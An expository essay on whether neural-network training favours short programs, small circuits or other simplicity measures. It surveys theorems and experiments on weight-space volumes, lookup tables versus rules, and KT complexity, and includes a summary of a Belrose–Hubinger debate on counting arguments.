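For networks, Bushnaq replaces the count of programs with a volume. Suppose each weight can lie anywhere in a fixed interval, with all settings equally likely. Pick a good setting w*, and let v be the fraction of all settings whose outputs stay within ε bits of those of w* on every possible input. A predictor that averages over all settings and updates on the data satisfies

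Σ H(μ, network) ≤ −log₂ v + Nε + Σ H(μ, w*).

The term −log₂ v now replaces program length. If one setting in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ behaves like w*, this term is again 5,000 bits. A tolerance of ε = 0.001 adds another 1,000 bits to the total over a million labels. The chip comparison is reflected in v, which idle parts make larger because many settings of an idle part give the same behaviour.

The argument so far does not connect v with program length. The bound holds for any family of functions with adjustable numbers, including polynomials, and Bushnaq doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs. He therefore states two conjectures that would connect v with program length.

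The first conjecture is that averaging over programs predicts almost as well as averaging over a network's weights, with a penalty for describing the network's design. Roughly, if many settings of the weights compute the same function, a short program must compute it too. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true, because a program with enough time and memory can simulate a network.

The second conjecture goes the other way. It bounds the network's error by

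C(μ*, M) + C(M, network) + Nε + Σ H(μ, μ*),

where C(M, network) is the cost in bits of making the network act as the machine M. If this held, every short program that runs within the caps would have a large share of the weight settings. The view that training favours short programs needs this conjecture, because otherwise a short program could occupy so small a volume that a longer rival beats it. Bushnaq labels it "likely false" for arbitrary designs.

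The design must at least be able to imitate a universal computer with limited time and memory. Some of its weights would act as an interpreter and the others would store the program. Recurrent networks can do this, and so can transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq originally thought this ability would be enough. In an early sketch, *Proof idea SLT to AIT* (2025), he hoped to prove the equivalence for transformers or recurrent networks, but later added a note that the sketch "contains many mistakes".

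The difficulty is that unused weights are constrained, whereas garbage bits after the end of a program can take any value. In a reply to a reader, Bushnaq imagines storing each bit of the program in one neuron. If the program is short, some neurons are left over, and a very negative bias (the constant added to a neuron's input) keeps them switched off. Their other weights can then vary quite freely, but the bias has to stay very negative. That restriction reduces the volume, and his attempted proofs end up multiplying the program length by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 2, a 5,000-bit program would be weighted as if it were 10,000 bits long. A preference for short programs might survive in that weaker form, but swapping programs for weights would no longer be as harmless as switching between two programming languages.

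### A network that tests for primes

In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) avoid the volume problem by choosing the network with the shortest description. They define a small programming language with whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, if-statements and loops, and show how to convert every program in it into a ReLU network. Each variable gets its own unit, and each statement becomes one or more layers.

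The conversion has to unroll loops. If no variable ever exceeds B, it makes B + 1 identical copies of the loop's layers. Each copy checks whether the loop should still be running, and passes on the updated variables if it should or the old ones if it shouldn't.

A description of the network lists its weights in order, but it may use a symbol that means "repeat this block k times", with k written in binary. The description of a million identical blocks is therefore only slightly longer than that of one block plus a 20-digit binary number. For a program with L statements and V variables, the length of the whole description is at most proportional to L³V²·ln B.

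Their theorem concerns the network with the shortest description among all those that fit n random examples perfectly. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new inputs from the same source is at most ε, provided that

n = (c·L³V²·ln B + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where c is a constant. The proof is a counting argument. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, and there are not very many networks with short descriptions. With enough examples, probably none of the bad ones survives. The network made from the true program always fits, so the shortest network that fits is at least as short.

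For primes, the examples are random numbers from 1 to N, each labelled prime or not prime. A suitable program multiplies every pair of smaller numbers and checks whether any product equals the input. It has 11 statements, 9 variables and values up to B = N². The expected error rate is at most proportional to ln N / n. Since only about one number in ln N is prime, a network that always answers "not prime" has an error rate of about 1/ln N. The bound is therefore informative only when n is much larger than (ln N)².

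For N equal to a billion, (ln N)² is only about 430, but the constants are large. With 11 statements and 9 variables, the formula gives about 90 million examples, or 9% of all the numbers in the range, before multiplying by the unspecified c. The slow growth is more impressive. For N = 10¹⁸ the formula gives only about 370 million examples, while a lookup table becomes a billion times longer.

The network can be far larger than the table it replaces, even though it has the shorter kind of description. The program has three nested loops, counting the one that carries out multiplication, and each becomes N² + 1 copies of its contents. For N = 1,000, the three repeat counts take only 60 binary digits to write down, but the innermost step appears about 10¹⁸ times in sequence. A table of the primes up to 1,000 has only 1,000 rows.

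Chatterjee and Sudijono also say that their results do not cover inputs longer than those in training. Each N has its own network, although the networks made from one program differ only in the number B and the repeat counts. In complexity theory terms, the program gives a uniform family of circuits, but each circuit is still fixed for one range of numbers.

### What a long running time costs

The repeat symbol lets a short program describe a long computation. Ordinary training has no equivalent. In a standard transformer, every layer has its own weights, so a loop that runs through 50 layers requires each layer's weights to implement the same step.

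Suppose the step takes 200 bits to specify, so random weights make a given layer perform it with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. If the layers are independent, all 50 perform it, as the loop requires, with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Suppose also that a table of 1,000 yes-or-no answers would do the same job, and that the network can store it using one bit per answer. Random weights then produce the table with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. They are 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely to produce the table than the loop, even though the loop is about 800 bits shorter as a program. If all 50 layers had to share one set of weights, the loop would be 2⁸⁰⁰ times more likely than the table.

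Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, find the same dependence on shared weights when they try to make a transformer's description length match program length. They write the program into extra tokens placed before the input and set the other weights so that the transformer interprets it. A program that takes t steps and uses s squares of tape needs a number of layers proportional to t and a context window proportional to s. The table gives the description length they can guarantee for a k-bit program, leaving out an additive constant.

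| How the weights are described | Description length is at most |
|---|---|
| Weights restricted to a few values, length of the prefix fitted to the program, layers share weights | k + log s |
| Same, without restricting the values | a multiple of k, plus log s |
| Prefix at its maximum length, layers share weights | a multiple of s |
| Prefix at its maximum length, each layer has its own weights | a multiple of s, plus a multiple of t |

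Running time is a factor in the last row, which describes an ordinary, uncompressed transformer. The table's figures are upper limits, so a cleverer encoding, such as one with a repeat symbol for identical layers, might give lower values. But the encoding would have to match something that training favours.

The number of bits needed also depends on where the network stores the program. Shaw and colleagues also consider storing it in the main weights, where most of a model's parameters are. There, the number of bits their construction needs for a k-bit program grows with k², so a 1,000-bit program would need on the order of a million bits. Again, this is the best they could show, and they did not prove that fewer bits would be insufficient.

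A network with a fixed number of layers cannot run some short programs step by step. A program that loops a billion times, for example, is out of reach for a hundred-layer network and exceeds any realistic caps in Bushnaq's guarantee. Training could still find a shallow circuit that computes the same function, as with parity, where gates that count replace a long chain of steps. But most complexity theorists believe that some efficient programs have no shallow equivalent.

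Models that write out their reasoning partly avoid this problem, because they reuse all of their weights for every token. Shaw and colleagues note that generating intermediate steps could allow a program to run for longer without a longer description, though they leave the construction to future work. A model that reasons at length is therefore more likely to implement a short program with a long running time than a model that makes a single pass through the same weights.

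### Whether gradient descent finds the short solution

Even a prior that matched program length exactly would describe a predictor that averages over every setting of the weights, whereas real training follows one path from a random starting point. Furman accepts that the difference is large and gives the example of pseudorandom functions, which have short programs but whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The averaging predictor would learn such a function quickly, since some settings of the weights contain the key, but gradient descent would fail for the same reason as with Fortnow's encrypted messages.

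Cryptography is a special case, but simpler functions can also be hard to learn, such as the parity of k chosen bits out of n. Specifying the chosen bits takes about k·log₂ n bits of program, or 56 bits for k = 10 and n = 50. A commenter on Furman's essay points out that training takes close to nᵏ steps, or about 10¹⁷ here, although ordinary linear algebra can identify the bits from a modest number of examples. The commenter also recalls an experiment in which a network had to output the parity of several easy image classifications. Learning failed at about four images when the network was trained only on the final answer, but it reached 20 when the network was also trained on the separate classifications.

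Shaw and colleagues tested this directly on the parity of whole strings. Their training objective adds the bits needed to describe the weights to the bits needed to correct the model's errors, so it explicitly rewards short descriptions. They also built a solution by hand, using a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights, so they could tell whether a poor result came from the objective or from a failure to optimise it.

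| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Errors only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Errors plus description | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Errors plus description | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The short solution scored more than 3,000 times lower on the objective being minimised than the one training found. Training from random weights still missed the short solution and produced a model that did little better than guessing outside its training range. A two-layer network that only had to copy its input failed in a similar way. This is strong evidence against any simple claim that training finds the shortest program, though it comes from small networks and one way of measuring description length.

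Furman suggests that gradient descent builds programs in stages. If simple programs lie on the way to more complex ones that share their parts, training could reach a complicated solution without searching the whole space. This idea, which he calls speculative, would explain why separate training on the easy classifications helped so much. It would also make the result depend on what a network learned first. Solomonoff's predictor has no such dependence, because it includes every program from the start.

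## The view that neither program length nor circuit size describes training

Program length and circuit size both come from the theory of computation, and some researchers think that neither has much to do with training. This view appears, for example, in the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope posted on the AI Optimists blog in February 2024.

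The essay criticises people who predict the result of training by counting the possible results of each kind. Its main example is a network trained on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such sums and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other sum wrong. If training picked one of them at random, the network would fail on new sums, but real networks generalise.

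Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. The essay cites work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for making mistakes on a separate set of data. The resulting networks fitted their training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones, even though their weights were usually close to those that ordinary training finds. Something must therefore make ordinary training favour the functions that do well on new data.

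### The exchange between Belrose and Hubinger

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, objected that the essay counted functions when it should have counted programs. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one function is that line, while many others pass through the same points and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. But by the padding argument described earlier, a huge number of programs compute the line.

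Belrose answered that training only adjusts the "parameters of an arithmetic circuit of fixed structure, size, and runtime", rather than choosing among programs or circuits of different sizes. On this view, Solomonoff induction and similar rules that favour small circuits or fast programs do not apply. Hubinger replied that it was "trivially easy" to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually did so. Belrose asked for an example in which all the programs had the same length, or all the circuits the same size.

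Fixed size alone is not a good reason to dismiss a prior based on program length or circuit size. For programs, Bushnaq's predictor in *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* answers this objection by starting with equal weight on all programs of one length. A similar argument works for circuits. Suppose that every circuit has 1,000 gates and all wirings are equally likely. A function that needs only 20 gates leaves 980 free to be wired in any way, while one that needs 900 leaves only 100, so far more of the circuits compute the first function.

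A better reason is that training changes only the numbers inside a fixed circuit. In both examples, the unused bits or gates can take any form. But an unused part of a fixed circuit may stay unused only if its numbers are within a narrow range, like the neurons that need a very negative bias to stay switched off. The share of weight settings that compute a function therefore need not follow its program length or gate count.

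The two also disagreed about whether the universal prior is neutral. Hubinger derives it by supposing that each new bit the universal machine reads is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Belrose objects that this produces an exponentially strong preference for short programs, which is a substantial assumption. The bits are unbiased, but the machine that reads them determines which functions the prior favours. A network contains no such machine unless its weights implement one.

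Hubinger and Belrose ended up fairly close on the choice of prior. Hubinger agreed that Solomonoff induction is wrong in many ways as a model of deep learning. He recommended replacing it with the closest prior that people can still reason about, and valued the formalism mainly as a check against logical mistakes. Belrose thought an obviously incorrect formalism was worse than none, and proposed the neural network Gaussian process, which is the distribution over functions that results from giving random weights to an extremely wide network. Hubinger welcomed this but warned that it is hard to draw conclusions from such a prior about high-level properties such as deception.

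### Parameters that cannot be identified

Description-length theory has a separate problem with neural networks. Murfet (2024) warns in *Simple versus Short* that the theorems in classical statistics connecting short descriptions with Bayesian prediction cover only "regular" models, which neural networks are not. People often assume that the connection carries over to neural networks.

A regular model must have identifiable parameters, meaning that different settings produce different behaviour. The line y = ax + b meets this requirement, but a network unit that computes a·ReLU(bx) does not, because doubling b and halving a leaves the output unchanged. When a is 0, changing b also has no effect on the output.

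In a regular model, n examples determine each parameter to within about 1/√n, so writing one down takes about ½·log₂ n bits. With a million examples, each parameter takes about 10 bits, and the total for the model is proportional to its number of parameters. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models that are not regular, replaces this count with a number λ, called the learning coefficient, so the whole model takes about λ·log₂ n bits.

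The coefficient λ depends on how quickly the error grows as the parameters move away from a good setting. For example, a model might have one parameter w whose best value is 0. If the error grows as w², the values that keep it below 1/n form an interval with a width proportional to n^(−1/2), and λ is ½. If the error grows as w⁴, the interval is wider and λ is ¼, so with a million examples, specifying w takes 5 bits instead of 10. The coefficient also depends on the data, so counting parameters is not enough to find it.

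Murfet applies this to programs by imagining a universal machine that sometimes misreads a symbol of its code. In a binary code, a symbol contributes up to ½ to λ. If the program still gives the right answers after up to s misreadings of that symbol, the contribution is at most 1/(s + 2). Tolerating one misreading would reduce the penalty for that symbol from 10 bits to at most 6.6. Of two equally long programs that fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning could therefore favor the one that corrects errors. A program can correct errors by running several times and taking a majority vote, which makes it slower and its unrolled circuit larger.

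Nobody knows whether network training has a similar preference, and Murfet says the relation between Bayesian learning and training is not understood. Bushnaq's volume bound still holds despite the objection, because it measures the region of weight settings that behave alike, and redundant parameters do not weaken it. But the objection does mean that classical theorems cannot be used to get from volume to program length.

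### Measuring what random weights compute

Researchers can estimate a network's prior over functions, rather than assume one, by giving the network random weights many times and recording which functions it computes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did this for functions that take 7 bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew 100 million random settings of the weights for a network with 10 layers and 40 units per hidden layer. The prior probability of a function f, written P(f), is the probability that the network computes f when its weights are random.

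They also varied the standard deviation of the random weights, σ, from 1 to 8. In networks with tanh units, large weights produce a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. This weakens the preference for simple functions without changing the network's design, so they could test whether that preference makes the network generalise. In ReLU networks, σ hardly affects the prior, which resembles that of the tanh network at σ = 1.

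To measure a function's complexity K, Mingard and colleagues compressed its table of 128 answers. At σ = 1, the probability P(f) falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halves it, as in the universal prior. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. These effects nearly cancel, so the network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity.

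A slightly weaker preference for simple functions would not offset the greater number of complex ones. If P(f) fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, functions with K = 120 would have about a thousand times as much total probability as functions with K = 20. The researchers estimate that at σ = 8 the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. Complex functions still dominate because there are so many of them.

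The difference carries over to training. For each target function, the researchers trained 1,000 networks until they fitted 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested them on the rest. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training inputs, and choosing among them at random does no better than chance on the others. On simple targets, networks that started with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than those that started with σ = 8. The σ = 1 networks most often found a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks typically found more complex ones. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

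Mingard and colleagues then tested whether the prior could predict what training finds. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, so one that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries. The researchers grouped functions by complexity and multiplied each group's prior probability by the average probability that its five most accurate functions would fit the data. The result closely matched the complexities that gradient descent reached, for both values of σ and several target functions. For this small network, training behaves much like drawing random weights until they fit the examples. But the match is between distributions of complexity, so it does not show that training and random sampling find the same individual functions equally often.

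They found a similar pattern with networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Larger initial weights and more layers both led to more errors on new images. These networks were too big for the full calculation, so the researchers used a different measure of complexity, based on how densely the boundaries between classes are packed.

### Compressible tables

For the 7-bit functions, the measure is Lempel–Ziv complexity, which splits the table of answers into words that have not occurred before and counts them. A table that alternates between 0 and 1 splits into very few words, while a table of coin flips splits into many.

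Lempel–Ziv complexity can't distinguish short programs from small circuits because it measures repetition, which usually makes both possible. For example, if the second half of the table repeats the first, the function ignores one of its input bits, so a program can skip that bit and a circuit can leave it unconnected. The measure also misses short programs whose output looks irregular. A short program can print the first 128 binary digits of π, but their Lempel–Ziv complexity would be about the same as that of coin flips. Functions with tables like this would be the most useful for separating program length from other kinds of simplicity.

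Seven input bits are also too few for a good test. No function on 7 bits needs a program much longer than its 128-bit table, and a change of programming language can shift program length by a few dozen bits. Tables this small also don't show whether training is more likely to produce a small program that loops a million times or a larger one that finishes quickly.

Mingard and colleagues report that other measures give similar results. One candidate is the Boolean complexity that Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) define in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They rewrite a function as an OR of ANDs, make that formula as small as they can and count its operations. This resembles circuit size, but the two can differ greatly. The parity of 7 bits written this way needs 64 ANDs of all seven bits, or 447 two-input operations not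 counting the NOTs, while a chain of the four-gate blocks described earlier needs only 24 gates.

Belrose prefers to measure simplicity by frequency, which is how much a function's output changes with its input. Under weak assumptions, the Gaussian process prior favours low-frequency functions. Parity has a short program and a small circuit, but it has the highest possible frequency because flipping any bit changes the answer. Frequency therefore explains why Shaw and colleagues' transformers did not generalise on parity better than program length or gate count does.

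### What determines the volumes

Random sampling can only measure the most probable functions. With 100 million samples, a function whose probability is far below 10⁻⁸ will almost certainly not appear, and the average function on 7 bits has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The researchers estimate that even the simplest functions at σ = 8 have a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Studying larger networks therefore requires a theory of which functions occupy more of the weight space.

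Such a theory has to explain why networks differ from other adjustable functions. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* points out that simple functions do not dominate the parameter space of polynomials. Bushnaq's conjectures are one attempt at such an explanation. Belrose is right that nobody should assume the answer is program length, but the measurements don't rule it out. In the one system where researchers could estimate the prior over whole functions, it closely resembled a preference for short descriptions.

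EleutherAI, an AI research group, got less encouraging results when it estimated the volume around a single setting of the weights by moving in random directions until the network's outputs changed too much. The group varied the number of layers, the type of unit and the size of the weights. Earlier work had suggested that larger weights and extra layers produce more complex functions, so the group expected smaller volumes in those cases, but did not find them. When it trained networks on modular addition, two types of unit gave similar volumes, although networks with one type more often switched from memorising to generalising. These results cast doubt on using the volume around one trained network as a general measure of its simplicity. They do not directly contradict those of Mingard and colleagues, because a function's total share of the weight space can include many separate regions.

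The optimiser may also introduce biases that sampling random weights would not reveal. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from these biases.

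## What a lookup table costs in program length, gates and weights

A table of random answers takes up about the same number of bits wherever it is stored. If trained weights are an advice string, memorising would still seem easier for a network than for a program, because a network with a trillion weights has plenty of room for a table of a few thousand answers, while a program that contains the same table is long and so has very low probability under the universal prior. But programs and circuits differ mostly in the size of the rule that could replace the table.

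### A thousand random answers

Suppose someone labels 1,000 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings by flipping a coin for each. The list of labels is 1,000 bits long. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one such list in a thousand has a program that short. A program of little more than 1,000 bits is always enough, because it can contain the list and a few instructions for finding an entry.

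To compare this with gates, suppose each gate can compute any function of two bits. XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, then counts as one gate instead of the four used earlier. Sergeev's *A relation between additive and multiplicative complexity of Boolean functions* (2013) cites the classical result that almost all functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates. The formula is accurate only for large n, but for n = 10 it suggests about 100 gates, compared with about 1,000 entries in the list. Each gate holds more information than an entry, because its description must give its type and the two wires that feed it. That takes about 12 bits per gate, even allowing for the gates being listed in any order, so 100 gates hold roughly as much information as the 1,000 entries.

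Researchers estimate how many bits each weight can hold by training networks on random data and measuring how much of it the networks can reproduce. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per weight for transformer language models. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.785 bits per weight in small two-layer transformers. Storing 1,000 random bits would take about 280 weights at the first rate and about 1,270 at the second. Training uses only part of the 16 or 32 bits a computer stores for each weight, but a table twice as long still takes about twice as many weights.

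### Why tables look cheap in a network

P/poly allows advice of any polynomial length. The advice can therefore include a table with n + 1 or n² rows, but not the full table for n-bit inputs, which has 2ⁿ rows. Proving that a family of networks is in P/poly therefore does not show whether the networks rely on small tables.

Another part comes from a network's file being the same size whatever the values of its weights. A thousand random answers would take up about 300 weights out of a trillion, but those weights could not then be used for anything else. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of weights, because training methods limit pure memorisation and structured knowledge takes up much of the capacity. This is a theoretical argument for a modelling assumption, not a measurement,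 but it is a good reason to doubt that a network can store random answers without losing capacity it needs for other things.

Unlike the two considerations above, unrolling makes a rule larger. A table that is longer than a rule as a program can therefore need fewer weights in a network, if the rule takes many steps and the table has few entries. This combination is unusual, as the next three examples show.

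### Addition modulo 113

The full table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 answers. Each takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. The expression (a+b)%113, where % gives the remainder after division, computes the same answers in nine characters, or 72 bits.

The circuit is small too, with 90 gates in total. Sergeev (2026), in *Complexity of basic boolean operators for digital circuit design*, lists 5n − 3 as the exact number of gates needed to add two n-bit numbers. Each input fits in 7 bits, so adding them takes 32 gates and gives an 8-bit sum. A second adder, with 37 gates, adds 143 to that sum. Since 143 is 256 − 113, the result overflows past 8 bits exactly when the sum is at least 113, and the remaining 8 bits are then the sum minus 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, and 150 + 143 = 293, which overflows and leaves 37. The overflow bit then selects between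 the original sum and the reduced one, which takes three gates for each of the 7 output bits, or 21 in all.

By the same counting as before, most random tables of this size need around 5,000 gates. Such a table needs more than 50 times as many gates as the rule, and a program more than 1,000 times as long.

The rule's advantage over the table may shrink further in a trained network. At Song and Ye's rate, the full table would take about 111,000 weights. They trained transformers on half of the pairs for modular division, a related task, and estimated that memorising those answers would take about 55,000 weights. The smallest networks that answered nearly perfectly on both halves had only slightly fewer weights than that. So a rule fits into fewer weights than the table, but training seems to need far more weights to find one than a hand-built circuit would suggest.

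### Parity of 100 bits

A full table for the parity of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A program can compute the same function with a loop of a few lines, and a circuit can do it with a chain of 99 XOR gates, which has a depth of 99. Because the bits can be combined in any order, combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, reduces the depth to 7 with the same 99 gates. Unrolling the loop therefore takes few gates, even in a shallow network.

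Another solution counts the 1s and looks up the count in a table. The count is between 0 and 100, so the table has 101 rows, with answers that alternate between 0 and 1. Counting takes fewer than 500 gates with the five-gate blocks that make up Sergeev's adder. If the circuit writes the count in binary, the last digit is the answer, so it needs no table. A network may instead represent the count as the size of a single number, in which case its output has to change direction about 100 times as that number grows. Each unit in one layer of ReLU units adds one bend to the output, so a single layer needs about 100 units, which amounts to storing the table. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that transformers are well suited to this method because attention can do all the counting in one layer.

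The table has no row for a count of 101, so this solution can fail on strings of more than 100 bits. It still works on longer strings with at most 100 ones, if the count stays accurate. Supporting strings of length n takes n + 1 rows, and P/poly allows a table of that size as advice without counting the work needed to produce it.

A reader cannot tell the table of counts from the chain of gates by program length, just as with the complete table for modular addition. The difference appears only when someone extends them to longer inputs.

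### A hash function applied a million times

A hash function scrambles its input into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, returns 256 bits, and nobody knows how to predict them without running the function. A program of a few thousand bits can apply SHA-256 to a ten-bit input, then apply it to each successive result until it has run a million times. Going from one application to a million adds only a few bits to the loop counter.

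*'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, a public collection of circuits, includes one for the core of SHA-256. It has 22,573 AND gates, 110,644 XOR gates and 1,856 NOT gates, about 135,000 in total. A million copies chained together have 1.35 × 10¹¹ gates. The longest path through one copy contains 1,607 AND gates, so the unrolled circuit is more than a billion gates deep, far too deep for a hundred-layer network to evaluate in a single pass.

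But there are only 1,024 possible inputs, so the table takes 1,024 × 256 = 262,144 bits, or 32 kilobytes. A simple circuit for it starts with a decoder, which has one output wire for each possible input and switches on the matching wire. The decoder takes slightly more than 1,024 gates. Each output bit is an OR of the wires for which that bit should be 1, which is about half of them. With 256 output bits, the total is about 132,000 gates, slightly fewer than one application of SHA-256 needs and about a millionth of the number in the unrolled program. Circuit size does not include the work of running the program 1,024 times to fill in the table.

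The following table compares the costs. The last column uses 3.5 bits per weight.

| Function | Full table | Program | Circuit for the rule | Weights to store the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random answers | 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits | no rule exists | 290 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 87,000 bits | about 70 bits | 90 gates | 25,000 |
| Parity of 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ bits | a few lines | 99 gates | 3.6 × 10²⁹ |
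| SHA-256 applied a million times to 10 bits | 262,144 bits | a few thousand bits | 1.35 × 10¹¹ gates | 75,000 |

The repeated hash is the only example in which the table needs fewer gates than the rule, and this holds only for short inputs. Each additional input bit doubles the size of the table but hardly changes the size of the unrolled program. At 30 bits, the simple circuit for the table has about 1.4 × 10¹¹ gates, as many as the unrolled program, and for longer inputs the table needs more. No network could hold the full table for a page of text. If a language model uses tables in place of slow rules, they probably cover small parts of a task, such as a fact about one or two words.

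### What a step of running time costs

SHA-256 is easy to unroll because it performs the same operations in the same order on every input. Many programs decide as they run which part of memory to read next. A circuit has fixed wires, so each copy of such a step must be able to reach every location the program might choose. Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, bound the cost for a Turing machine that can jump to any position in its input. If it runs for t steps on n input bits, there is an equivalent circuit whose size is at most proportional to

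t·(t² + n).

With 1,000 steps and 1,000 input bits, this upper limit is about 10⁹ gates, times a constant. Many programs unroll into far fewer gates. A machine that moves along its tape one square at a time needs only about s·t gates, where s is the number of squares it uses, as in the grid described earlier.

Program length ignores this cost. Allender and colleagues define a measure called KT complexity that includes it. Write all of a function's answers as one long string x, so that bit i of x is the answer to input number i. A description d is valid for time t if a fixed universal machine, given access to d, a position i and a proposed value for bit i, can decide within t steps whether the value is correct. Then

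KT(x) = the smallest possible value of |d| + t,

where |d| is the length of d in bits. The time t is what one bit of one answer takes, not what printing the whole string would take. Without this choice, the KT complexity of parity on 100 bits would be at least 2¹⁰⁰, because just writing out the answers takes that long.

Leonid Levin had earlier proposed a similar measure, Kt, which adds log₂ t instead of t, so doubling the running time adds one bit. For the repeated hash, a billion steps add only about 30 bits, and the short program scores much lower than the table. Under KT, the same program scores at least a billion. Allender and colleagues also prove that no string x has a KT complexity much above its own length, because the description can contain x itself. The table therefore scores little more than 262,144 under KT, which is lower than the program's score, just as the table is smaller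 when measured in gates.

KT is related to circuit size in both directions. Write S for the size of the smallest circuit that computes the function, and K for its KT complexity. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem states that

S ≤ K⁴ and K ≤ S².

The proof uses the same two conversions as the proof that advice strings and circuits are equivalent, with the description d in place of the advice.

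Allender and van Melkebeek explain in *A Comment Regarding KT and Circuit Size* that the second inequality fails if circuit size counts only the connections between gates. A string of n zeros then has a circuit of constant size, but its KT complexity grows with log n for many values of n, because the description has to determine the string's length. Counting the input wires too fixes the theorem.

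Polynomial relations like these can show that a family of functions with low KT complexity has small circuits, but they are too loose to rank two particular solutions. For example, they allow a function with a KT complexity of 1,000 to have any circuit size up to about 10¹². KT also depends more on the choice of universal machine than program length does, because changing the machine can multiply KT by a constant times the logarithm of KT but changes program length by at most a constant.

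### Small weights in a network with loops

Training adjusts weights rather than gates or program steps, so counting gates or steps doesn't directly describe what training favours. Weight decay comes closer. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights that don't help reduce the error drift towards zero. Storing a table requires nonzero weights, so weight decay continually penalises the table, even in a network with plenty of spare weights.

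*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) relates this cost to program length for looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Each repetition adds a blank position to the context, so the context serves as an unlimited tape. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ and lies within fixed limits. The norm is the sum of |w|ᵖ over all weights w, so p = 2 gives the sum of squares. Each nonzero weight contributes at least δᵖ, so the number of nonzero weights is at most the norm divided by δᵖ.

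Let K now stand for a function's program length. Musat proves that, among all the looped transformers that compute the function,

minimum norm / δᵖ ~ K / log₂ K.

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. If K is a million bits, the right side is about 50,000.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program by listing its N nonzero weights. Neurons with no nonzero incoming weights are useless, and deleting them leaves at most about N neurons. Recording each nonzero weight's position within its row of a weight matrix takes about log₂ N bits, and its row and value add a few bits on average. A fixed program that simulates transformers can run the network from this list, so the function has a program of about N·log₂ N bits. A network that computes a function with program length K therefore needs at least about K/log₂ K nonzero weights.

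The other half turns a program into a network and has to store about log₂ K bits per nonzero weight. Each weight can take only a few values, so its value cannot hold that many bits. Musat stores the program in the positions of the nonzero weights. A matrix with 100 rows and 100 columns has 10,000 cells, and there are about 2¹¹¹ ways to choose 10 of them. The positions of ten identical weights can therefore store 111 bits, or about 11 per weight.

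The network must then read its own weights. It keeps a row pointer and a column pointer, and reads one cell per repetition. It writes the result to the context, where a fixed interpreter runs the recovered program. If the matrix has b rows and b columns, reading it takes b² repetitions but only about 11·b extra weights. The interpreter adds the same number of weights for every program.

This works only because the network has loops. It stores the reader and the interpreter once and reuses them for as long as the program runs. Without loops, it would need another copy of both for each step. The theorem therefore has no term for running time, and applying the hash a million times instead of once barely changes the minimum norm. Musat expects the same result for most looped designs that can imitate a universal computer, and language models that write out their reasoning may come close to this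 case.

The ratio approaches 1 very slowly. With the matrix size in Musat's proof, a program of a million bits needs about 375,000 nonzero cells, more than seven times K/log₂ K. A program of 10¹² bits still needs about twice K/log₂ K. Other matrix sizes give lower ratios, but the theorem is about very long programs and gives little guidance about a rule that takes a few hundred bits.

### Small weights in a network without loops

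In networks without loops, weight size is related to circuit size instead. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proves this for residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer has its own weights and adds a correction to its input. The theorem covers functions of real numbers, which a circuit can only approximate. Circuit size is therefore defined for each permitted error ε, as the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute the function's binary digits to within ε.

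Jacot's norm, R, is roughly the sum over all weights of each weight's absolute value times how strongly the output depends on that weight. A large weight with little effect on the output adds little to R.

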